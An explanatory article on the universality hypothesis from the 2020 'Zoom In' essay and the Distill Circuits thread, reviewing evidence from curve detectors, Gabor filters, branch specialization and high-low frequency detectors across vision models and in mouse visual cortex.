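# The universality hypothesis in "Zoom In" and the Distill Circuits thread

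## What "Zoom In" claimed, and how strongly

The universality hypothesis is the conjecture that separate artificial neural networks, even ones with different designs and training data, develop analogous internal parts and connect them in analogous ways. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave the hypothesis its current form in March 2020, as the last of three claims about how such networks work inside. All six authors worked at OpenAI. The essay opened the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in the online journal Distill, which presented the series as early-stage exploratory research. The thread became a starting point for mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks.

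The hypothesis covers both whether the same parts recur across networks and whether networks build those parts in the same way. These questions can have different answers.

Some vocabulary is necessary first. A neural network of the kind in the essay is a stack of layers, each containing many neurons, and a neuron is simply a number that the network computes from its input. To compute neuron $j$, the network multiplies the value of each neuron $i$ in the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and an offset, and replaces a negative total with zero:

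$$a_j = \max\left(0,\ \sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i + b_j\right)$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_{ij}$ and the offsets $b_j$. The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Image networks add convolution, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so each neuron acts as a single detector running everywhere. The connection between two neurons is then a grid, perhaps 5 by 5, and each entry gives the effect of the earlier neuron firing a little above, below or to one side of the later one. The thread concentrated on InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to examine one at a time.

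### Three speculative claims

"Zoom In" makes three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and the second is that weights connect features into circuits. Olah and colleagues held that people can study both features and circuits rigorously. The third claim, in full, is: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

"Zoom In" calls its three claims speculative and borrows their format from the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Schwann proposed that the cell is the unit of structure in living things, that it is both a distinct entity and a building block, and that cells form freely, much as crystals do. Biologists kept the first two, but the third was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues mentioned it deliberately, because they saw value in stating a strong version of a belief even where it might fail.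 They also meant their own claims both as empirical statements about networks and as normative ones about how it is useful to think of networks. In the normative sense, universality is advice to look for recurring parts, and that advice could be useful even if the recurrence turned out to be patchy.

"Zoom In" defines a feature as a scalar function of the input. In practice, a feature is a direction, meaning a weighted sum $\sum_i v_i a_i$ of the neurons in one layer. A single neuron is the special case in which one $v_i$ is 1 and the rest are 0. The paper counts a feature as meaningful if it responds to a property that a person can put into words, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear.

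Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to several unrelated things. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle common property behind the mixture. They called such neurons polysemantic and acknowledged that they were a major obstacle, because a single connection between two neurons with five meanings each has to represent 25 connections between meanings. Their explanation was superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over many neurons that mainly detect other things. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, for example, one neuron detects cars by finding windows above wheels, but in the next layer the car feature appeared to be spread over a set of neurons that mostly detect dogs. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, so a network could store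 extra features with little interference as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

Superposition became a working assumption for much of the field, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class it as a hypothesis for large language models, because polysemantic neurons can arise without it. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the car-and-dog circuit had been misread, because nothing later in the network reads the supposedly hidden car feature back out. Cammarata also estimated that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative values, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) described work at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They reported that a neuron contributed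 two unrelated concepts to a language model's output at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

The dispute matters for universality because it affects what researchers should compare across networks. If features mostly coincide with neurons, researchers can match the neurons of two networks. If features are directions spread over many neurons, a failure to match neurons is weak evidence that the features don't recur.

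The second claim is about circuits, which are subgraphs of the network whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weights between features in adjacent layers. If the features are directions $u$ and $v$ rather than single neurons, the edge between them is $uWv^{T}$, where $W$ is the matrix of weights between the two layers. In one example, which spans four layers of InceptionV1, the network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other at each step. The pathways then join in neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues noted that the network could have done something much cruder, such as responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

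"Zoom In" also named circuit motifs, which are more abstract patterns that recur across many circuits, such as "unioning over cases" in the dog-head circuit. It suggests that motifs might matter more than individual circuits in the long run. This suggestion gets less attention than the third claim, but it allows for a looser kind of universality, in which networks share motifs but implement them with different circuits.

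### The standard of proof

Li, Yosinski and colleagues had explored the idea behind the third claim in 2015, when they asked, under the name "convergent learning", whether different networks learn the same representations. By 2020 there was evidence that separate networks can develop highly correlated neurons and similar hidden layers. Olah and colleagues found this evidence highly suggestive but not conclusive.

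Suppose one network has a neuron that detects fur texture and another has a sophisticated detector for dog bodies. Their activations will correlate across a large set of photographs because most photographed dogs are furry, even though the two features differ in important ways. A fur coat on a hanger should activate the first neuron but not the second. A collection of ordinary photographs may contain too few such images to reveal the difference. Someone who already doubts that networks contain meaningful features can therefore accept every correlation in the literature without changing their mind.

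Measures that compare whole layers also have this problem. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) reviewed the methods that followed the 2015 work, such as canonical correlation analysis and centered kernel alignment, which score how similar the activity in two layers is. They thought it unclear whether these methods measure what researchers want, since networks are highly nonlinear and may learn similar features in different ways.

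Olah and colleagues wanted researchers to characterize several features and then rigorously demonstrate that those features, rather than correlated ones, form in many models. They had seven arguments that could be used to characterize a feature, ranging from synthetic images that vary one property at a time to a reimplementation of the detector with weights set by hand. For circuits, a researcher also has to find analogous features over several layers of several models and show that the same weight structure connects them in each model.

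The claim depends heavily on the words "analogous" and "same", but the essay defines neither exactly. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) distinguished five respects in which parts of two models can correspond: their function, their position in the network, the stage of training at which they develop, their relations to other components, and the region or structure they occupy in weight space. Of these, the 2020 standard mainly requires a match in function and relations. Two curve detectors that do the same job and draw on the same kinds of detectors in earlier layers would meet it even if one formed much later in training than the other.

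"Zoom In" says its only evidence for universality is "anecdotal", because the authors had not yet invested enough in comparing networks. They had seen a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, in several well-known image classifiers. The same features appeared in models trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of the usual ImageNet, and in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch. All of this evidence is about features. For circuits, the essay's section on universality contains only an argument by extension. Everyone accepts that the first layer of a vision model learns Gabor filters, which detect striped patches, so later layers might converge too, and recurring features might connect in the same ways. This argument is a good reason to investigate, but it does not replace a comparison of weights. "Zoom In"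 calls universality "likely true" and leaves open whether the low-level cases are the exception or the rule.

Some later accounts are less careful. Chughtai and colleagues credited the essay with demonstrating universality in image models and showing that the underlying circuits are analogous, which is more than the essay claimed. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues, describes the ambition more accurately, saying that the thread as a whole "tried to extend" the older idea of convergent learning from features to circuits.

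Olah's own language also became bolder. In a 2021 podcast interview, Olah said that the same features and circuits form even when the data and architecture differ, found the recurrence of circuits the most remarkable part, and described a network as "literally learning the same weights". By then the thread had added detailed studies of both feature families, which may explain some of the change in tone. Olah's phrase cannot be quite literal, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary and two architectures may have weight grids of different sizes. But the weights between features that a researcher has already matched could follow the same pattern in both networks.

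### From strong to weak

Olah and colleagues described a range of possibilities. If universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" that applied across models. At the other extreme, the hypothesis would be mostly false and each network would have to be studied separately. In between, only some findings would transfer from one network to another.

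The essay does not name these positions. The labels "strong" and "weak" universality come from later papers, which define them differently. Chughtai and colleagues define strong universality as the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, and weak universality as the claim that there are common underlying principles, which any given model realizes in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review by Bereska and Gavves, defines the strong version similarly but limits it to "core" features and circuits, in models with similar tasks, data and techniques. This narrower claim is easier to defend, because a difference between two networks counts against it only if the difference is in their core features or circuits.

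Barez and colleagues define the two forms differently. In their survey, weak universality is convergence in algorithms or recurring computational patterns, whatever the internal representations, and strong universality is convergence of the representations themselves. The same finding can therefore be classified differently. A curve detector that recurs with the same wiring in several models would be some evidence for strong universality under the definitions of Chughtai and colleagues, but Barez and colleagues list recurring features and circuits, and cite "Zoom In" itself, as support for the weak form. This difference in definitions may explain much of the apparent disagreement over whether evidence favours strong universality. The definitions of Chughtai and colleagues fit the 2020 claim better because they concern features and circuits, as the claim did, but they don't clearly cover a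 mixed result in which features recur and circuits do not.

The later definitions are also narrower. Olah and colleagues wrote "across models and tasks", while the strong versions of 2023 and 2024 cover only models with similar training. The original claim clearly applies to a network that classifies scenes and another that classifies objects, but it is debatable whether the later versions do.

In statistical physics, universality means that very different systems behave alike at large scales because most microscopic detail ceases to matter. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, explain universality through the renormalization group, a technique for tracking which effects survive as one zooms out, and offer convergent evolution as a second analogy. "Zoom In", by contrast, drew its comparisons from cells, anatomy and the periodic table,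 and claimed that the fine detail itself recurs. Evidence of universality in the physicists' sense gives that claim little support. For example, Simon and colleagues report that image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise. This shows that the networks compute nearly the same function, but not whether they use the same circuits to do so.

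### If universality is false

Several recent papers treat universality as nearly essential to interpretability. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) says the task of interpreting large models "becomes dire" if universality fails along with the manifold hypothesis, the idea that networks learn by finding a lower-dimensional structure in their data. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) goes further, calling the effort to understand language models without universality "practically doomed to failure".

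In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality turned out to be false, this would not be completely fatal to circuits research, as the failure of the first two claims would be, but it would decide what form the research takes. They drew a comparison with biology. If every species had cells with a completely different set of organelles and proteins, biologists might give up on cells in general and study a few important species. Without universality, interpretability researchers would likewise have to pick out the few models that matter most to society and "hope they stop changing every year".

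The argument for the more pessimistic view is largely that findings wouldn't transfer. If each network solves a task in its own way, researchers can't use a circuit found in one model as a guide to the next. That would seriously limit generalization, but researchers could still understand a single network well. Trott distinguishes research that aims to characterize one model from research that aims at general laws, and a map of one model's circuit can be enough for the first. For example, Chughtai and colleagues reverse-engineered small networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, although the precise circuits varied from one training run to another.

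Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also make a broader argument: if small networks can solve one task through wholly different circuits, a large language model may contain many such circuits for the same task, and finding them could be combinatorially difficult even in that one model. Sawant and Krejčí also describe a combinatorial problem, but their reason, that each network could develop its own unshared procedures, is the transfer problem again. The single-model argument would threaten circuits research if it held, but it assumes that variety between networks implies variety within each one, which does not follow from the failure of universality. Universality would not remove the danger either, since every large model might contain the same large set of redundant circuits.

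The milder view of 2020 is therefore more defensible, although a failure of universality would affect some research more than others. Work on small toy networks would suffer most, because much of its value depends on whether its findings transfer to the models people use. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that, if universality is false, researchers should shift their effort to scalable, more automated methods that they can apply directly to the models of interest. The harm would then depend on how much work it takes to study each new model from scratch. In 2020 it took a great deal of work. After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, Olah and colleagues judged that they had only begun to understand a single vision model.

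## Gabor filters and curve detectors across vision models

The first layer of an image network is the easiest to compare across networks because its weights connect directly to the red, green and blue values of the pixels. Researchers can display a neuron's weights as a small colour picture and see which pattern excites it. Later layers are harder to read because, as Olah (2020) stressed in the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, their weights make sense only to someone who already understands the neurons they connect.

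Most first-layer neurons are either colour-contrast detectors or Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges:

$$g(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2 y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda}+\psi\right)$$

Here $x'=x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta$ and $y'=-x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta$ are the image coordinates rotated by an angle $\theta$. The cosine produces the stripes and the exponential confines them to a patch. The wavelength $\lambda$ is the width of one light-and-dark cycle. Light and dark alternate in the direction $\theta$, so the stripes run at right angles to it. The phase $\psi$ shifts the stripes within the patch. The size of the patch depends on $\sigma$ and its shape depends on $\gamma$. A value of $\gamma$ below 1 stretches the patch along the stripes.

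A neuron with these weights fires at an edge or stripe of the right orientation and width. Adding half a cycle to $\psi$ reverses the sign of every weight. Gabor filters almost always come in such opposite pairs, in InceptionV1 and in other vision models, and each filter in a pair responds to the edges that the other misses. Some neurons in InceptionV1's second layer add the two together, so they respond to an edge whichever side is dark.

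Hardly anyone disputes that Gabor filters recur across vision models, so "Zoom In" starts from them and extends its argument to later layers and then to circuits. The extension to circuits is the weaker of the two, since two networks could compute the same feature from different earlier features. Even the claim about Gabor filters covers only models "trained on natural images".

### AlexNet's divided first layer

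The thread's strongest evidence that features recur comes from AlexNet, an image classifier. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes training it on two graphics processors, with the first two layers split into two branches that exchanged no information until they rejoined after the second layer. Each branch had 48 first-layer filters. In every training run, whatever the random starting weights, one branch's filters became largely indifferent to colour and the other's became largely colour-specific.

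Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) found in *Branch Specialization* that the split is robust. Black-and-white Gabor filters gather in one branch and coarse colour detectors in the other when researchers retrain AlexNet, when they divide the first few layers of other architectures in two, and when they train those models on the Places scene photographs instead of ImageNet. Nothing in the design assigns colour to a branch, so this regularity is more surprising than the presence of Gabor filters alone. But Voss and colleagues did not say how many networks they trained, so it is hard to tell how often the pattern fails.

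Voss and colleagues explain specialization as a feedback loop. The early part of a branch benefits from forming features that the later part can use, and the later part builds on those features. That could explain why branches specialize, but not why they keep dividing features in the same way. The researchers suspected that the division already exists in ordinary networks and that branching only exposes it.

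To test this, they turned to InceptionV1, whose first two convolutional layers have no branches. They took the matrix $W$ of weights between those layers, replaced each weight with its absolute value, and applied a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a sum of simple patterns:

$$|W|=\sum_k s_k\,u_k v_k^{T}$$

In each pattern, $u_k$ gives every first-layer neuron a score, $v_k$ gives every second-layer neuron a score, and $s_k$ measures how much of the matrix the pattern accounts for. First-layer neurons with similar scores tend to connect to the same second-layer neurons. Because the analysis uses absolute values, it measures how strongly neurons connect but doesn't distinguish excitation from inhibition.

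The largest pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, and the next appeared to separate fine detail from coarse. Both patterns occurred in networks trained on either ImageNet or Places365. This suggested that a layer with more than two branches would also divide by fineness of detail. Voss and colleagues built a small ImageNet model with four branches in its first layer, which divided roughly this way into a fine black-and-white branch, a medium and mostly black-and-white one, a medium colour one and a coarse colour one.

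This analysis is the closest the thread came to comparing circuits across networks, because it covers weights as well as features. But the comparison is coarse. It suggests that colour neurons and black-and-white neurons have largely separate connections in one architecture trained on two datasets, but it doesn't show that matching second-layer neurons connect to matching first-layer neurons through weights with the same signs and spatial arrangement. Voss and colleagues also reasoned that if two models share features, "presumably the same weights exist between them". That presumption is the universality hypothesis's claim about circuits, and it still needs to be tested separately.

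### Do curve detectors detect curves?

Beyond the first layer, the best-studied case is a family of ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, in its own range of orientations. "Zoom In" gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves rather than something that merely accompanies them.

One argument that these neurons detect curves uses feature visualization, in which researchers start from noise and adjust an image until a chosen neuron fires as strongly as possible. The result is always a curve, even when the procedure explicitly rewards variety. Everything in the image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the method establishes a causal link, whereas a collection of photographs might show only a correlation.

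Photographs are still needed to learn what a neuron does in practice, because an optimized image shows only its most extreme response. Cammarata studied one neuron, 3b:379, which fires in about 11 percent of cases, in detail. Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way, without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired for each. The neuron fired more strongly for clear curves than for imperfect ones.

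However, the neuron very rarely fires strongly, and many images that excite it weakly contain no obvious curve. The researchers therefore multiplied each level of activity by how often it occurs, to find how much that level contributes to the neuron's average output (its expected value). Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of that average. Some of the rest came from faint curves that Cammarata had missed when labelling the images, which the researchers found by tracing which parts of an image had excited the neuron. The 55 percent figure is consistent with a neuron that mainly detects curves, but on its own it would not rule out a minor second role.

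Drawn curves gave the researchers more control. The most effective curves raised the neurons' activity up to 24 standard deviations above average, while straight lines and sharp corners had much less effect. Changes in colour and brightness hardly mattered, but tiny changes in orientation or curvature could alter the response drastically. The researchers also rotated photographs that excited one neuron. As its response faded, the neuron for the next orientation began to fire, so together the neurons cover all orientations apart from a few gaps.

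The remaining three arguments are based on the circuit: how the network builds curve detectors, how later layers use them, and whether a person can rebuild them from scratch.

InceptionV1 contains curve neurons in four successive layers. The first assembles lines and tiny curves from Gabor-like segments. Curve detectors in the second, mixed3a, respond to their own orientation and weakly to the opposite one. The connection from a mixed3a curve detector to one in the third layer, mixed3b, is a 5 by 5 grid of weights. When the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights lie along an arc, with zeros or small negative weights around it. The mixed3b detector thus adds up evidence for small curves tangent to the larger one at each point. When the orientations are opposite, the weights along the arc are negative. This inhibition probably helps explain why mixed3b detectors lack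 the weak response to the opposite orientation. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the detector.

This account simplifies the network in two ways. The 5 by 5 grid is the product of two successive sets of weights, and multiplying them ignores a step in between that sets negative values to zero. The account also leaves out many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues did not understand.

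In the next layer, detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature draw on the curve neurons, as expected. The most demanding check was to rebuild the circuit without training. Olah described a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers of an empty network. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2021) compared the result with InceptionV1 and found that the artificial curve neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. The algorithm researchers had read from the weights is therefore enough to detect curves. This does not show whether other trained networks use the same algorithm, but the rebuilt circuit gives researchers a specific pattern to look for in their weights.

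### The comparison that did not appear

There is much less published evidence from other networks. Olah and colleagues showed feature visualizations of curve detectors from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 beside those from InceptionV1. These pictures are better evidence than correlated activity, because a neuron that responded only to fur would be unlikely to produce a clean arc. But they cover only one of the seven arguments. The thread reported the full set of tests only for InceptionV1 and did not show the curve circuit's weights in any other model.

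Curve detectors in many models, including some trained on Places365, also respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers called this effect combing. It doesn't seem necessary for detecting curves, so its recurrence suggests that the similarity between models goes beyond the fact that they all detect curves.

The cause of combing is unknown. Combing might reflect the data, since wheels have spokes and clocks have marks around the rim. It might also be a by-product of a convenient way to wire a curve detector. Edge detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1 already receive inhibition from perpendicular lines, and this inhibition could be reused in the wiring of a later neuron. Only the second explanation would make combing a sign of shared circuits.

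The researchers originally planned a single paper on curve neurons, then divided it into three, on behaviour, circuits and model comparison. The first two came out in 2020 and 2021. The third, which would have tested the strong claim most directly, is missing from the thread's index and does not seem to have appeared anywhere else. In the 2020 talk, Olah still listed how far features and circuits recur across models as an open question, and mentioned unpublished work by Gabriel Goh on finding the differences between networks.

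Later work on InceptionV1 has changed what such a study should compare. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites the activity $x$ of a layer as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it is present. Some of the directions matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves in orientations that no single neuron covered, filling several of the gaps in the family. Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a leftover detector for both orientations, which shrank as Gorton made the autoencoder sparser.

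This shows how superposition makes it hard to match neurons across networks, since another network might use a single neuron for an orientation that InceptionV1 spreads over several. However, Gorton studied only InceptionV1 and presented the results as early examples.

Gorton's results also qualify the evidence about branches. Voss and colleagues had found all 30 of mixed3b's curve-related neurons in its 5x5 branch, which holds only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons, and put the odds of this happening by chance below 1 in $10^{20}$. When Gorton trained an autoencoder on the whole layer, curve detectors were again among the features most concentrated in that branch. But even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 percent of its positive weight there, and many other features seemed to be spread across branches. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using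 k sparse autoencoders*, reported that animal features cluster in the 5x5 branches of several later layers. That study also used InceptionV1, and Voss and colleagues had only an impression that branches for curves are common in other networks.

### Shared photographs and shared design

Every network in the 2020 evidence was a convolutional network trained on photographs, so some common features would be expected. A sceptic could attribute all the recurring features to the networks' shared data and design.

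The influence of the data is more an explanation of universality than an argument against it. If edges and curves are useful for describing photographs, and training reliably finds them, the hypothesis could be true for that reason. Olshausen and Field reported in 1996 that an algorithm for encoding natural images sparsely, without object labels, develops filters much like Gabor filters. The statistics of photographs may therefore account for much of the first layer.

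But if photographs cause these features, there is little reason to expect them in networks trained on something else. Places365 is a mild test of this, because scenes and objects both contain many edges and curves. InceptionV1 also has detectors for parted fur, probably because ImageNet contains many dogs. Olah noted in the 2020 talk that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed largely to lack meaningful features like those in ImageNet models. The data objection therefore barely weakens the narrower, later definitions of strong universality, but it does count against an unrestricted reading of the original claim.

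Shared design is a weaker explanation for curve detectors. Convolution forces a network to reuse each detector at every position, but not at every angle, so it can't explain why curve detectors come in families that cover all orientations. Vision transformers provide some more direct evidence because their architecture is different. They cut an image into square patches and use attention, which lets each patch draw on information from any other.

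*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on three vision transformers and labelled about 6,600 of the resulting features by hand. It repeated the Circuits thread's orientation test on one of the three, a standard image classifier, and found curve detectors in the second layer, each tuned to a particular angle and together spanning the full range. The transformer architecture still affected the features. Those in the early layers tended to follow the patch grid, and one corner detector fired only if the corner fell within a single patch.

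The same researchers traced how the transformer builds a detector for upper-half curves. Colour-contrast features feed a line detector, line detectors feed a simple curve detector, and lines and curves together feed the more complex upper-half detector. They called this "mechanistically similar" to InceptionV1. This similarity is the best evidence so far that different models build their curve detectors in similar ways, and a shared convolutional design cannot explain it.

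The match is only in the order of the parts, though, and the evidence for it comes from one traced circuit. The links are gradient-based estimates of how much one feature affects another, not weights read from the network. The method also averages each feature over all image patches, which removes the spatial arrangement, so we can't tell whether the transformer also gathers evidence along the curve's tangent, as InceptionV1 does.

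## High-low frequency detectors in vision models and in the mouse brain

"Zoom In" offered two families of features as evidence for universality, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. Many people would guess that a vision network detects curves, but high-low frequency detectors are much harder to guess, so it is more surprising if separate networks develop them.

Spatial frequency is the number of light-and-dark cycles per unit of distance. For plain stripes it is $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the width of one cycle, as in the Gabor formula. A photograph contains many frequencies. Fur, wire mesh and small print have a lot of fine, high-frequency detail, while a clear sky or an out-of-focus background contains mostly low frequencies.

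In *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), Schubert, Voss and colleagues described fifteen neurons in InceptionV1's mixed3a layer that fire when one side of their field of view contains high frequencies and the other contains low ones. Biologists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals, and it is easy to imagine how a network could build them from edges. The researchers had no similar reason to expect high-low frequency detectors, and Olah and colleagues wrote that these neurons confused them at first.

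The tests resembled those for curve detectors. Optimized images always had fine texture on one side and a smoother pattern on the other, even when the procedure rewarded variety. The photographs that excited one of the neurons usually showed a sharp, textured object against a blurred background, such as the mesh of a microphone or the head feathers of a hummingbird. But it also fired for the brushed metal of an MP3 player beside its shiny screen, and these detectors can fire where there is no object boundary. The researchers then drew patterns with a different frequency on each side, varying the orientation and the ratio between the frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen covered the full circle.

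A sudden change in the fineness of detail often marks the edge of an object, and the next layer, mixed3b, mainly uses high-low frequency detectors to find these edges. Schubert and colleagues ranked the neurons in mixed3b by how strongly they connect to the detectors, and eight of the top twenty helped to detect boundaries. One of the eight, which fires at vertical boundaries, combines high-low frequency detectors with detectors for edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. It responds in roughly the same way whichever side has the finer detail, which makes sense because the object could be on either side.

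### Splitting the weights into two factors

Judging by its weights, InceptionV1 seems to build its high-low frequency detectors from neurons that respond to fine or coarse texture in any orientation, placing the two kinds on opposite sides. It could instead have used earlier neurons that already respond to a change in a particular direction. Most of the strong connections from the layer below, conv2d2, come from two groups of neurons, one for fine textures and one for coarse. At positions where the fine-texture group excites a detector, the coarse-texture group inhibits it. The same two groups feed all of the high-low frequency detectors.

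To check that the groups were real, the researchers used one-sided non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of weights as the sum of a few simple patterns. With two patterns, the approximation is:

$$W_d(c,p)\approx h(c)\,S^{\mathrm{HF}}_d(p)+l(c)\,S^{\mathrm{LF}}_d(p),\qquad h(c)\ge 0,\quad l(c)\ge 0$$

Here $W_d(c,p)$ is the weight from neuron $c$ in the earlier layer, at position $p$, to detector $d$. The values $h(c)$ and $l(c)$ are the neuron's shares in the high-frequency and low-frequency factors, and they are the same for every detector. The maps $S^{\mathrm{HF}}_d$ and $S^{\mathrm{LF}}_d$ show where each factor excites or inhibits detector $d$. The method is one-sided because the shares must be non-negative but the maps can have either sign.

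In a simplified detector for fine detail on the left and coarse detail on the right, the high-frequency map could be $+1$ on the left and $-1$ on the right, and the low-frequency map the reverse. If each factor has an activity of 1 where its kind of texture is present and 0 elsewhere, the detector responds as follows:

| Image | High-frequency factor | Low-frequency factor | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
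| Fine left, coarse right | +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| Fine on both sides | +1 − 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse on both sides | 0 | −1 + 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse left, fine right | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Schubert and colleagues also tested the factors with synthetic patterns of a single frequency. The high-frequency factor responded to high frequencies and the low-frequency factor to low ones, and orientation had little effect on either. There were some exceptions to the scheme, such as a neuron in conv2d2 that already responds to a contrast between textures. Its weights suggest, however, that it serves as another source of high-frequency signal and that its built-in direction isn't used.

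In InceptionV1 the two maps are near mirror images, with excitation in one where the other has inhibition. This symmetry is less informative than it looks. If the maps are exact opposites, the formula reduces to $(h(c)-l(c))\,S^{\mathrm{HF}}_d(p)$, a single spatial pattern to which some neurons contribute positively and others negatively. Because the method doesn't allow negative shares, it has to split any such set of weights into two groups with opposite maps. But it doesn't determine which neurons end up in each group. The groups could have been detectors for two different colours, so the division into fine and coarse texture is a real finding about the network.

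### The same factors in other networks

Schubert and colleagues then looked for the same neurons and factors in other vision models. They measured a layer's depth as its index divided by the number of layers.

| Network | Similar neurons | Depth | Both factors shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | Yes | 33% | Yes |
| AlexNet | Yes | 29% | Yes |
| ResNetV2-50 | Yes | 29% | Yes |
| InceptionV4 | Yes | 33% | No |
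| InceptionV3 | Not in this comparison | Not given | Yes |
| AlexNet trained on Places | Three candidates | Not given | No |

The matches are individual neurons, not combinations of neurons that the researchers chose to imitate InceptionV1. According to Schubert and colleagues, each network's detectors also together cover all orientations. The detectors appear at strikingly similar relative depths, although AlexNet has so few layers that moving its detectors by one layer would change their relative depth by more than ten percentage points.

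The evidence for high-low frequency detectors comes closer than the evidence for curve detectors to the standard that "Zoom In" set for circuits. The thread showed the curve circuit's weights only in InceptionV1, but it showed the inputs to high-low frequency detectors and the spatial arrangement of their weights in four networks.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Schubert and colleagues showed each neuron beside its "most similar" counterpart in InceptionV1, so some of the resemblance comes from the selection. They did not say how many networks they had searched or whether any lacked the detectors. They also extracted the two strongest factors in each network, but the method returns two factors whether or not the neurons fall naturally into two groups. It would help to know how much of the weights the two factors account for, and whether the same procedure gives different results for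 neurons that are not high-low frequency detectors. Outside InceptionV1, they identified the factors from optimized images alone, without the synthetic frequency test.

The method also treats the network as linear. To connect layers that are not adjacent, it leaves out the steps that set negative values to zero, which the researchers acknowledged is "not a great approximation". This is a smaller problem for the comparison between networks, which used neighbouring layers. InceptionV1 also passes the signals from conv2d2 through a small set of intermediate neurons, which may have made its two factors unusually clear, but similar factors appeared in networks without this bottleneck.

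AlexNet is probably the weakest match. Its detectors are in the second layer, directly above the Gabor filters and colour detectors, so it had no earlier texture-contrast neurons to build them from. The deeper networks had more ways to build them. Nothing in the factorization favours a split by frequency, so the recurrence of that split across networks is good evidence that several convolutional classifiers build this feature in broadly the same way. However, the evidence covers only one step of the circuit. The researchers traced how later layers use the detectors in InceptionV1 but did not compare this across networks.

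### A prediction about biology

"Zoom In" also proposed a much bolder test, in which artificial networks would predict a feature unknown in biology and biologists would then look for it. Olah and colleagues wrote that finding it would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Curve detectors could not be used for this test because biologists already knew of them. Some neuroscientists had suggested to Olah and colleagues that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate, but the suggestion did not specify a species, a brain area or a measurement that would count as success.

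In February 2026, Ding, Tran and colleagues reported in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* that they had found neurons that look like a match for the high-low frequency detectors in vision models. The neurons were in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. On the first day of an experiment, they showed a mouse 5,100 photographs from ImageNet and recorded the activity of thousands of neurons. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict how each neuron would respond to any image. The predictions were fairly accurate, with a median noise-corrected correlation of 0.71 across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice.

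The researchers used the trained model to synthesize the image that would excite a given neuron most. They then generated 20 variations of it by minimizing:

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\left(0.85-\frac{r_i}{r_{\max}},\,0\right)-\lambda\min_{i\neq j} d(I_i,I_j)$$

Here $r_i$ is the predicted response to image $I_i$, $r_{\max}$ is the predicted response to the most exciting image, and $d$ is the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images. The first term penalizes any image that falls below 85 percent of the maximum response. The second increases variety by pushing the two most similar images apart, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the terms. On a later day, the researchers showed the images to the same mice and recorded from the same neurons. The variations evoked about 75 percent of the response to the most exciting image, somewhat less than the model had predicted.

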